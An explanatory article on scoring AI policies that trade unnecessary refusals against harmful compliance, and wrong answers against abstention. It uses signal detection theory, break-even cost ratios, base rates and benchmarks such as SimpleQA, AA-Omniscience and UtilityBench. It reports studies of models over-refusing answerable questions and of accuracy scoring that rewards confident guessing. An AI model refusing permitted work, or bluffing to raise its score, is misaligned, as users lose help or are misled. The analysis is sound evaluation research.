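# Scoring AI policies that trade one failure type for another

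## How two policies can fail differently, and ways to score them

An AI policy is a system's rule for when to answer, refuse, flag or act across many cases. Scoring a policy means summarising its record over those cases so that an evaluator can compare it with another policy's record. The comparison is easy when one policy makes fewer mistakes of every kind, but often each policy makes more of one kind and fewer of another. A chatbot that turns away many harmless questions may help fewer criminals, and a screening program that sends more healthy people for further tests may miss fewer tumours. The same difficulty arises in factual question answering, content moderation and driverless cars.

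Evaluators can use a failure count, which treats every failure as equal regardless of how much harm it does. They can weight the two types of failure differently. They can estimate the net outcome, which is a policy's benefits minus its harms, each weighted by its size. Or they can compare the policy with a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without it. These methods can rank the same two policies differently on the same data.

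### The four outcomes

In any single case a policy either acts or holds back, and either course may have been the right one. That makes four outcomes, two of which are failures. For an assistant that receives both harmful and harmless requests, they look like this:

| What the assistant does | Which course was right | Outcome | Name in signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answering | Useful answer | Correct rejection |
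| Answers | Refusing | Harmful compliance | Miss |
| Refuses | Answering | Unnecessary refusal | False alarm |
| Refuses | Refusing | Correct refusal | Hit |

The last column comes from the statistical study of how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies it to chatbots by treating a harmful request as the signal and a refusal as the response. The names can mislead because they depend on what the evaluator counts as a positive response. A "false positive" is an unnecessary refusal if refusing counts as positive, and a wrong answer if answering does. An "omission", a failure to say or do something that was needed, can also mean either an assistant refusing a harmless request or a filter letting a harmful one through.

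The two failure rates have different denominators. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of benign prompts refused and the harmful compliance rate as the share of toxic prompts complied with, so neither rate alone gives the number of failures in a day's traffic.

Treating the choice as either answering or refusing is a simplification, because an assistant can also ask what the user means or give only the safe part of an answer. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses, and their refusal analysis counts these, along with full answers, as "not a refusal".

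### Caution and discrimination

An assistant might score each request for how dangerous it looks and refuse every request above some threshold. If its developer lowers the threshold, it will refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. This exchanges one type of failure for the other without improving the assistant's judgement. An assistant with better judgement would score harmful requests higher and harmless ones lower, so it could reduce both types of failure.

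Signal detection theory measures the two things separately. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the system separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

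Suppose two policies each handle the same 1,000 requests, 800 harmless and 200 harmful. Policy A makes 100 unnecessary refusals and 10 harmful errors (here, complying with a harmful request). Policy B makes 20 unnecessary refusals and 40 harmful errors. A therefore refuses 95% of harmful requests and 12.5% of harmless ones, while B refuses 80% and 2.5%. Both have a d′ of about 2.8, so they distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well, but their criteria, or thresholds for refusing, are roughly −0.25 for A and 0.56 for B. A is in effect B with a lower threshold, so choosing between them only trades unnecessary refusals against harmful errors.

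Real systems often offer such trades. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models the same test requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Discriminability (d′) changed much less, and the changes were less consistent. More detailed instructions lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d′ at about 2.4. The models differed widely from one another in d′. Rewriting a prompt therefore mostly moves the threshold, while switching models may change the quality of judgement, the threshold or both.

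Because of cost, the researchers tested the three frontier models on only 28–30 requests each, too few to rank those models against the others. The main pattern is more reliable, since it reappeared when they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests. A small language model labelled the responses, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with the final label 69% of the time.

### The break-even cost ratio

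B has fewer failures, 60 against 110. Counting failures is equivalent to measuring accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, and it gives every failure the same weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain this equivalence in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and object to the equal weighting. Their example is criminal sentencing, where maximising accuracy counts a wrongful imprisonment the same as a wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, which suggests that many evaluators weight failures equally without deciding to.

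Suppose instead that a harmful error costs r times as much as an unnecessary refusal. Write U for a policy's unnecessary refusals and E for its harmful errors. Its total cost, in units of one unnecessary refusal, is U + rE. Policies A and B cost the same when

U_A + rE_A = U_B + rE_B

which rearranges to

r* = (U_A − U_B) / (E_B − E_A)

This r* is the break-even cost ratio, which in the example is (100 − 20) / (40 − 10) = 80/30, or about 2.7. If a harmful error is twice as bad as an unnecessary refusal, A's weighted total is 120 and B's is 100, so B is better because its total is lower. If it is three times as bad, the totals are 130 for A and 140 for B, so A is better. The evaluator only needs to know whether the true ratio is above or below 2.7, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree about that.

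A third policy, C, has 16 unnecessary refusals and 8 harmful errors, fewer of each than either A or B. The formula therefore gives a negative ratio when C is compared with either one, and no real weighting of the two failures is negative. C is better under every weighting, so in decision theory it dominates A and B. Its d′ is about 3.8, so its advantage comes from better discrimination. However, better discrimination does not guarantee dominance, because a system with a badly placed threshold can still have more failures of one type.

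A policy may not score best at any value of r, even if no single rival has fewer failures of both types. For example, a policy with 60 unnecessary refusals and 30 harmful errors scores better than A only when r is below 2, and better than B only when r is above 4, so it never scores best of the three.

One way to set r is to find the probability of harm at which a decision-maker is indifferent between refusing and answering. If a request has probability p of being harmful, refusing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and answering it has an expected loss of rp, so refusing is better once p exceeds 1/(1 + r). A system that starts refusing at a 10% chance of harm therefore behaves as if a harmful error were nine times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, provided that its probabilities are accurate. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes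 the same link in medicine. A low threshold may suit preventive statins, whose harms are relatively small, and a higher one suits major cancer surgery. In tests of factual knowledge, the designer can fix the penalty for each wrong answer in advance.

All of this treats harmful errors as equal, though they seldom are. If one of B's 40 errors did more damage than the other 39 together, the evaluator would have to add up the sizes of the harms, and the score would then be an estimate of the net outcome.

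### Base rates

The figure of 2.7 also depends on the mix of cases. The base rate is how common a kind of case is in actual use, and in the example 20% of requests were harmful. Millard and colleagues write expected loss as a sum with one term for each type of error: its cost, times the share of cases in which it can occur, times the rate at which it does occur there. With π for the share of requests that are harmful, the break-even ratio becomes

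r* = [(F_A − F_B) / (H_A − H_B)] × (1 − π) / π

The first factor belongs to the two policies and the second to the traffic. Leaving A and B exactly as they are and changing only the traffic gives these results per 1,000 requests:

| Share harmful | A: unnecessary refusals + harmful errors | B: unnecessary refusals + harmful errors | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 + 30 | 10 + 120 | 0.4 |
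| 40% | 75 + 20 | 15 + 80 | 1 |
| 20% | 100 + 10 | 20 + 40 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 124 + 0.5 | 25 + 2 | 66 |

A has the lower total failure count when 60% of requests are harmful, but when 1% are, A is the better choice only if a harmful error is more than 66 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. Test sets often resemble the top rows of this table. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's main pool, 600 of the 850 requests were unsafe. This doesn't undermine their analysis, because they keep the two failure rates separate, but a total failure count on such a pool would be a poor guide to everyday use.

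How far anyone can trust an alarm also depends on base rates. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through a hypothetical defence against callers who use AI to imitate someone's face or voice. It stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through. Its precision, the share of its interventions that are justified, is 47.6% if 1 call in 100 is an attack. At 1 in 1,000 it is 8.3%, or about eleven false alarms for each attack stopped, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.9%.

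For this reason *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% as well as on its balanced test set, where precision is higher than moderators would see in practice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a comparison of detectors for AI-generated images, reports that at a base rate of 1% a single detector has a precision of 0.57 and a combination of several detectors only 0.13, because the combination raises false alarms 9.4 times as often. This reverses the practical reading of the original test results. Precision also leaves out the cases that a detector misses. Ho and colleagues add that the acceptable level of precision depends on the burden of an intervention. Many more false alarms can be justified when the intervention is a call back before a large bank transfer than when it is the blocking of routine calls.

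### Visible and hidden errors

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows about every failure. Outside a test, an evaluator learns of most failures only if someone notices them, blames the system and reports them. An error is visible if this is likely to happen.

Public lists of AI incidents leave out many cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, record it and pass the record on, and then a database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. The losses multiply, so if half of the cases passed each of these six steps, 1 in 64 would reach the list; if nine in ten passed each step, more than half would. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English-speaking victim passes much more easily than slow or diffuse harm. Mengesha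 and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone identifying the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges the same bias towards acute, legally visible and alarming events.

More reports do not necessarily mean more harm, because raw counts also depend on how widely people use a system and how readily they report problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, so its own figures can make it look worse.

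Relying on complaints can reverse a comparison. Suppose users complain about half of all unnecessary refusals, which they notice at once, but only one in ten harmful errors. At the original 20% base rate, the complaints would include 50 refusals and 1 harmful error for A, and 10 refusals and 4 harmful errors for B. The apparent break-even ratio would be 40/3, or about 13, which is five times the true one. An evaluator who rightly believes that a harmful error is five times as bad as an unnecessary refusal would choose B from the complaints, although A is better. A list of newsworthy incidents would probably bias the comparison the other way, since it would include some of the harmful errors and hardly any of the refusals.

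Visibility also affects the people who set the policy. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to errors of commission, such as approving a drug that proves harmful, relative to errors of omission, such as keeping a good drug from patients. They argue that the agency's wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse. Patients injured by a bad drug can be counted and interviewed, while most of those a delayed drug would have saved never learn of it.

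### Baselines

A score of 110 or 60 failures means little until the evaluator compares it with an alternative. Evaluators use six baselines, each to answer a different question.

| Baseline | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Is the policy better than having no policy at all? |
| Always abstaining | Are the system's answers or actions worth the errors that come with them? |
| People as they are | Would harm fall if the system replaced the people who now do the task, lapses included? |
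| A careful person | Does the system meet the standard expected of someone competent and attentive? |
| The previous system | Is the new version an improvement, and has it become worse at anything? |
| The next best source | Where would the user have turned otherwise, and with what result? |

Policies can also be compared with answering everything and refusing everything, which requires no extra data. Clinical researchers routinely plot the equivalent baselines, "treat none" and "treat all", and Millard and colleagues explain that a model counts as useful only where it beats both. In the original example, answering everything produces 200 harmful errors and refusing everything produces 800 unnecessary refusals. Answering everything is best if a harmful error is less than an eighth as bad as an unnecessary refusal. B is best when a harmful error is between an eighth and 2.7 times as bad, A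 is best between 2.7 and 70 times, and refusing everything is best beyond 70. When only 1% of requests are harmful, answering everything beats both policies until a harmful error is about three times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. Below that ratio, the choice between A and B hardly matters because both are worse than no policy.

In other settings, measuring the "doing nothing" baseline requires an experiment. Ho and colleagues propose running the same simulated attacks with and without a defence and crediting the defence only with the difference, since some attacks fail without it. In one real attempt, a caller impersonated a Ferrari executive, and the recipient stopped him by asking a question that only the real executive could have answered. If a detector had been running, that failed call would have counted as a success for the detector in a simple tally.

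The remaining baselines affect the cost ratio, r. An unnecessary refusal does little harm if the user finds a sound answer elsewhere a minute later, but a lot if the assistant was the only source within reach. Harmful compliance adds less danger when the user could find the same instructions with a web search. Two evaluators can therefore agree on every count and still put r on opposite sides of 2.7 because they assume different alternatives for the same user. Even if they agree on the alternatives, they may still disagree about which policy is better, since two policies with equal totals can harm different people.

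## Factual questions: guessing or saying "I don't know"

Short factual questions are the simplest place to apply a break-even ratio, because each one has a single right answer and an evaluator can check every reply. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, which means declining to answer because it is unsure. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 such questions that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results of two of the company's smaller models on it:

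| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first by two percentage points. But o4-mini also gave a wrong answer to three questions in four, nearly three times as many as gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half the test. To take those errors into account, let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points. L is the error penalty. The average scores per question are then

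gpt-5-thinking-mini: 0.22 − 0.26L

o4-mini: 0.24 − 0.75L

The two are equal when L = 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04, so the guesser scores higher only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. Because OpenAI rounds its percentages, the exact break-even could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, but even 0.06 is a very small penalty for misinforming someone.

The always-abstain baseline, which answers "I don't know" to every question, scores 0 whatever the penalty L for a wrong answer. It beats o4-mini when L is above 0.32 and gpt-5-thinking-mini when L is above about 0.85. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1, and o4-mini scores −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04.

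That doesn't make either model useless, because whether a model beats always abstaining depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Suppose nine in ten of a user's questions are easy ones that both models get right, and the tenth is like those in SimpleQA. Then gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 92.2% of the questions correctly and 2.6% wrongly, and always abstaining beats it only when L is above about 35. The break-even between the two models is still 0.04, since the easy questions add the same amount to both scores. A test with only hard questions can therefore compare two models fairly but still be misleading about whether either is worth using.

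### The threshold for answering

The error penalty also determines when a single answer is worth giving. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

while abstaining scores 0. Answering is better when p is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

This t is the correctness threshold. Solving the same equation for L gives the penalty that a threshold implies, L = t / (1 − t).

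| Error penalty (L) | Correctness threshold (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. He showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad errors and rejections are. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections. The rule also matches the earlier one for refusing harmful requests, with L in place of r.

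Plain accuracy gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, so L and t are both 0, and any chance of being right justifies an answer. OpenAI's example is a model that has no information about someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing would earn about three points and produce about 997 false statements, and an accuracy ranking would put the guessing model ahead of one that always abstained. If L were 1, guessing would lose more than 99 points per 100 questions on average.

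Guessing weakly dominates abstaining under an accuracy score, because a guess never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions. If it had guessed on those and been right on only one in twenty, its accuracy would have risen to 24.6%, above o4-mini's, but its error rate would have gone from 26% to about 75%.

OpenAI argues that this is one reason language models still state falsehoods with confidence. Most public rankings report accuracy alone, so developers who want to rank well have a reason to train models that guess. OpenAI says that adding a few tests that penalise errors will not help much while hundreds of others reward guessing, so the main tests need new scoring rules. It adds that accuracy can never reach 100% in ordinary use because some questions are unanswerable, but a model can always avoid a wrong answer by abstaining.

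The mathematics of the incentive to guess is beyond dispute, but it is harder to say how much of the problem it explains. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored slightly lower than its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers do not always follow accuracy rankings. The two models also differ in many ways besides their readiness to guess, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scoring.

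### Frontier models told the scoring rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended their earlier OpenAI argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

One part of the study concerned a consistency check. Such checks usually ask a model the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies disagree. The group's 2025 preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, has an example of what such a check can catch. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in autumn, and their disagreement was a sign that the model was guessing.

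In the *Nature* study, the consistency check cut errors but lowered accuracy, as one would expect from a filter that stops some right answers along with many wrong ones. In an invented example, a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and a check withholds 30 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, so the model ranks lower on accuracy with the check. With the error penalty included, the scores are 60 − 40L without the check and 55 − 10L with it, so the check improves the score when L is above about 0.17. Kalai and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they stated the scoring rule in the prompt.

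Their rule gives the model a threshold t and tells it to abstain if its probability of being correct is lower. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. This is the error penalty on a different scale. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L. Moon (2026) reproduces the four models' results on the error-penalty scale, where always abstaining earns 0, in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*:

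| Model | Score at L = 3 (t = 75%) | Score at L = 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but all eight scores are negative, so each model would have scored higher under both rules by never answering. The ranking also changes with the penalty. Gemini 3 Pro falls from first at L = 3 to last at L = 9, while Claude Opus 4.5 rises from third to first. The evaluator's choice of penalty therefore determines which model ranks first, even if the evaluator gives no reason for that choice.

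The scores also put a limit on how reliable the answers were. Moon gives an identity which, on this scale, becomes

score = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t) / (1 − t)

where coverage is the share of questions that the model answered. A policy therefore beats always abstaining exactly when its answers are right more often than t. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on at most about 70% of the questions that it answered under the 75% rule and at most about 80% under the 90% rule. For Gemini 3 Pro the limits are about 74% and 75%. The more questions a model declined, the further below these limits its accuracy must have been.

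These are 2025 models on a test chosen for its difficulty, and as the example with easy questions showed, a negative score on such a test is weak evidence about everyday usefulness. It does show that the models did not follow the prompt, because a model that knew its own chances of being right and applied the rule could expect to score at least 0 on questions of any difficulty.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

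The frontier models' increased abstention looks like they are partly following the rule. Moon tested whether that interpretation is justified. To follow a stated threshold t, a model must have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with t. An instruction that only makes abstaining easier could raise the abstention rate without the model making that comparison.

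The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from three stages of their training. Moon gave them 500 trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule at different thresholds. In half of the conditions the prompt had one more line, which told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

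| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that named abstention as an allowed reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who saw only the increase from 20% to 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

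A rate of 93% leaves little room for a further rise, but Moon also reports results for four other open models, whose abstention rates with the extra line were between 38% and 66%. Their rates rose by at most 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

Decisions on individual questions also conflicted with the rule. A model that follows the rule and whose beliefs stay fixed will not decline a question when it needs to be 50% sure and then answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, the 12 models' decisions across five thresholds broke this requirement on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst model's did so on 40%. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs, or that some of the reversals might be noise. In a further test, the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare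 that number with the threshold. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means decisions ignore the threshold and 1 means they follow it exactly.

Other wording changes also had large effects. At the 75% threshold, asking for a reply of only a few words lowered abstention to 9%. When the prompt gave no threshold and simply permitted the model to say "I don't know", abstention was 55%. Two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

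A high abstention rate can also mean that models withhold correct answers. With the extra line, the models answered only 7–9% of the questions and were right on just over 80% of those. On the prompt's own scale at t = 50%, they scored 0.025 points per question more than they would have by always abstaining. If they had answered exactly the questions they would have got right, they would have scored 0.237 points more than by always abstaining, so unnecessary refusals lost them nearly nine-tenths of the possible gain.

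Moon recovered part of it by having an outside program, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. Moon asked the model in a separate prompt whether its answer was true, then adjusted that self-assessment using questions with known answers. The program released the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded t. At the 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions and scored 0.092 higher than always abstaining. The method is sensitive to the questions used for the adjustment. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the method scored worse than always abstaining at the 75% threshold.

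The most extreme case comes from a smaller test on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Under the 75% rule, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of the questions and got all 24 of the others wrong.

Even counting abstentions takes judgement, because a model can avoid answering a question without saying that it doesn't know. Moon's main grader, a language model, judged each reply by its content, while a simpler program looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. In one comparison at L = 3, OLMo 3 scored −0.23 with the main grader and −0.54 with a score that used the simpler program. Nearly all of the difference came from what counted as an abstention. On a random sample of hand-labelled replies, the main grader agreed with the labels 97% of the time, and the simpler program 84%.

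The study did not test frontier models. Its largest model had 32 billion parameters, and in three model families the larger version responded more to the probabilities that Moon supplied. One of the 32-billion-parameter models scored 0.33 under the 75% rule, which is better than always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' four models also abstained more at higher thresholds on SimpleQA, while the small models that Moon ran on SimpleQA Verified showed no detectable rise in abstention between the 75% and 90% thresholds. The finding that the threshold makes almost no difference therefore probably does not fully apply to frontier models.

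The warning about abstention rates applies more generally. Moon reports that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose but still departed from it. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A frontier model's abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that it is applying the rule. An evaluator would also need to know which questions the model declined and whether those decisions changed sensibly with the threshold.

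### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has a public benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and argued that the popularity of accuracy-based tests probably makes models' factual answers less reliable. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no deduction for abstaining. In the terms used here, L is 1 and t is 50%, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

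Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate" beside the net score. As of 1 November 2026, each of the three measures had a different leader:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower effort setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
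| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It doesn't measure how often the model fails, or what share of its answers are wrong. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has a net score of 80 and a hallucination rate of 100%. Another with 10 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 81 abstentions has a net score of 1 and a hallucination rate of 10%, although it is wrong on almost half of the questions it answers.

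Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score, and the published figures are enough to estimate how often each was wrong. Fable 5.1 was correct on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was correct on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave roughly 9 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. The two models would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were a little over half the credit for a right one. Carbon is ahead under the benchmark's own penalty of 1, but someone who thinks a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good should prefer Fable 5.1 for questions like these.

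Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not among the top three on net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Argon's extra caution could put it ahead of Carbon, which made few errors itself, only at a penalty of roughly 4 or more. That corresponds to a threshold of about 80% or higher, which might suit some professional uses. A buyer can learn more from the three rankings together than from any one of them. Jackson and colleagues likewise advise choosing a model for the demands of its use rather than by general performance.

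Scores from the two editions are not comparable. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. The company also compared results on public and private questions across 86 models, to see whether models did better on questions that might have been in their training data. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

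OpenAI complained that tests with error penalties have little influence, while the main rankings are based on accuracy. This has changed somewhat. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking of models.

### When users state no penalty

People who ask a chatbot for a date or a name rarely state a scoring rule, so a test that states a threshold measures how a model behaves under an instruction it will seldom receive. Moon's results give this objection some support. Without the extra line, the small open models abstained on 4% of questions when the prompt contained no rule and on 24% when it contained the rule with a 50% threshold. The rate measured under the stated rule would have been a poor guide to how often the models abstain for ordinary users.

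The objection is a reason not to treat a stated-rule test as a measure of everyday behaviour. It doesn't support scoring by accuracy instead, since that sets the penalty for wrong answers at zero, which no user asked for either. A user who is told something false and acts on it is usually worse off than one who is told "I don't know" and looks elsewhere. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI also holds that it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. This implies that the penalty should be above zero, but not how large it should be.

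An evaluator can also avoid choosing a penalty by running the questions with an ordinary prompt and publishing the percentages of correct, wrong and withheld answers, as OpenAI did for its two small models. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits them. For OpenAI's models the choice hardly mattered, because one was better at every penalty above about 0.04. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 are closer, and reasonable users could prefer either one.

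Another way to avoid a single penalty is to average over all of them, if the model reports how confident it is. Suppose that a model says it has probability q of being right, that its true probability is p, and that the evaluator applies Kalai and colleagues' rule at every threshold from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The model counts as answering at each threshold below q, where its expected score is p, and as abstaining at each threshold above q, where it earns t. Its average expected score is

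pq + (1 − q²)/2

which is highest when q equals p. The model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, and both bluffing and false modesty cost it points. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

However, models may not report usable confidence. For nine of the 12 small models in Moon's study, at least 84% of the stated confidence levels were 90% or higher, yet the models in the study were right on only 35–61% of the questions when forced to answer. A proper scoring rule would penalize this overconfidence, but users still wouldn't know which answers to trust.

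Developers, unlike most users, can state a penalty for wrong answers. A company building a reference tool for lawyers could put a 90% confidence threshold in the system prompt, and a company making a quiz game could ask for a guess every time. A stated-rule test therefore measures an ability developers need. But using one threshold for a whole product is a compromise, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does far more harm than one about a film.

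Training has not yet made small models reliably follow a threshold for when to answer. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it on thresholds not used in training. It answered 17% of questions at the 30% threshold and 31% at the 50% threshold, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. At 75% it answered about 1%, but more than 90% when it was also asked to keep the reply short. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. At the untrained 75% threshold, it scored 0.09 points per question more than always abstaining would, though Moon ran that version only once.

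## Medical and other costly answers: wrong advice and missing advice

The factual tests above give every wrong answer the same penalty and score an abstention as zero, which assumes that declining to answer does no harm. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a separate error penalty for each question and penalizes unnecessary refusals. Medical researchers have gone further and estimated the harm done when a model leaves out advice that a patient needed.

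### The threshold when refusing has a price

UtilityBench has 15,000 items. Half are answerable questions from 17 existing tests on subjects such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that lack necessary information or rest on false premises. For these, the right response is to decline, ask for clarification or correct the premise, and all three count as refusals. The scores are:

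| Response | Answerable question | Question that requires a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −C | +1 |

L varies by question, while C, the penalty for an unnecessary refusal, is always 2. Lei and colleagues justify C by the extra work that follows when a user who gets no answer turns to customer support or another system.

As before, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. Refusing an answerable question now scores −C instead of 0, so answering is at least as good when

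p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C

which rearranges to

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C = 0 this is the correctness threshold from the factual tests. A higher C lowers the threshold:

| Error cost (L) | C = 0 | C = 2 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

If the penalty for refusing is at least as large as the penalty for being wrong, any guess scores at least as well as a refusal. The median error penalty in UtilityBench is 2, the same as the penalty for refusing, so a model would have no reason to refuse a question with that error penalty if it knew the question was answerable.

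Models don't know this in advance, however. Let a be the probability that the question has an answer, and p the probability of being right if it does. Answering then has an expected score of ap − (1 − ap)L and refusing has (1 − a) − aC, which makes the threshold

p ≥ 1/a − (1 + C)/(1 + L)

With L = 10 and C = 2, a 10% chance that the question is unanswerable raises the threshold from 0.73 to 0.84. At 50%, the proportion in UtilityBench, the threshold is above 1, so the model should refuse however good its answer would be. Much of the test therefore measures whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

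### How the error costs were set

Nobody has data on the harm from 15,000 possible mistakes, so Lei and colleagues had language models compare them. They showed a model four questions at a time and asked which would have the worst consequences and which the mildest if an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer. At least two models judged each of the 18,750 sets, and more were used when the first two disagreed. A statistical model then combined the choices into one continuous scale.

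The comparisons show only how large one cost is relative to another. To set the scale, the researchers fixed the median cost at 2, citing studies of monetary choices in which people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. On this scale, costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12.

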